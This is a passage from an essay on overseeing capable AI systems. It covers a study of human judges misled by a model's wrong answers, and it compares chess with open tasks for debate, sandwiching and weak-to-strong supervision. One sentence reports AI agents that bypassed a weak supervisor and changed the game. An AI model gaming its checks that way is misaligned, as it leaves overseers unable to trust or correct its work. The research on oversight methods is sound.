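Most of these experiments use language models instead of people as supervisors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used human judges and told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. A supervisor of a capable system will usually know this, which creates a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

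Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants guessed, discussed each question with the model, and then guessed again.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Based on the published figures, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, and with the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. They therefore made the results worse overall, even though they caught more than a third of the model's mistakes. People who override a chess engine have the same problem, as described earlier, but at a much lower error rate.

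Even 72 successes is too high a count of what the participants caught. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They were less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, but showed no clear improvement overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The models were from OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series, and better models would probably produce more convincing arguments for their wrong answers.

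Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people assisted by a model had outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, much as the human contribution to centaur chess did.

### How games differ from open tasks

A chess program can only make legal moves, so a judge never has to check whether the player has changed the game. The agents that skipped the weak supervisor did change the game, although the researchers had worked hard to make their tests difficult to exploit. In this respect games make oversight look easier than it will be. But people can also make open tasks easier to oversee by writing new rules, while a chess judge can't ask for a simpler position. For example, the rules can limit which files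 a system may touch or require that a program be split into parts that are easy to test.

Chess players also agree on the goal. In reward modelling, the chatbot is supposed to give replies that people prefer, but people want different things from a reply, which may be one reason why recovery was only about 0.1. If so, chess is again too optimistic a model. The evidence is mixed, however, because most of the human-tuned methods that Wen and colleagues tried also recovered only about 0.2, even on mathematics and code, where the goal is clear. A chess player also faces an opponent who looks for every mistake and punishes it. Few tasks outside security work have such an opponent, so an error that a supervisor misses may do less damage than it would in chess.

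The effect of chess's complete information is harder to assess. A chess judge sees the whole position, while someone supervising an AI agent may not know which files it read or what it left out of its report. This should make real oversight harder, and the low success rate in Mafia, where the roles are secret, is consistent with that. But debate may also help most when the judge lacks information. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments in which judges had to answer questions about a passage they couldn't read. Debaters helped by quoting the relevant parts, and the benefit shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. A chess experiment could therefore underestimate how much debate would help in real oversight.

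A judge can check a chess argument move by move, and a false claim that a line wins always breaks down at a particular point. An argument about economic policy may have no such point, so chess probably makes overseeing policy advice look easier than it is. But even a chess argument is hard to check when a win takes 66 moves and amateurs lose track after three. Some open tasks are much easier. A critic who thinks a program is faulty can supply one input that makes it fail, and the judge only has to run it, so chess probably makes overseeing code look harder than it is.

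The last difference is that nobody can dispute a minimax value. Two doctors may both want a patient to recover and still disagree about whether a treatment was a good choice, even afterwards. A supervisor then has no settled standard to apply, and a researcher has no reliable way to score the supervisor. Even automatic tests can be wrong. While running debates on another coding benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found tests that didn't match the task descriptions. These differences make games look easier to supervise, but in one way their standard is unusually harsh. A chess position may have one good move among twenty, and a move that narrowly misses a win scores the same as one that throws it away carelessly. An essay or a research plan can be good in many ways, and a supervisor who removes half its faults has still improved it.

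The nearest substitute for a tablebase outside games would be a large collection of answers in which experts had confirmed every error. Researchers could then show the answers to less expert judges and count how many errors they caught, a design called *sandwiching* because the system's ability lies between that of the judges and the experts. Such a collection would be valuable, but it could contain only the errors that experts can recognise. If chess authorities had compiled one for endings in 1980, it would have listed as a mistake the correct claim that two bishops beat a knight from the Kling and Horwitz position.
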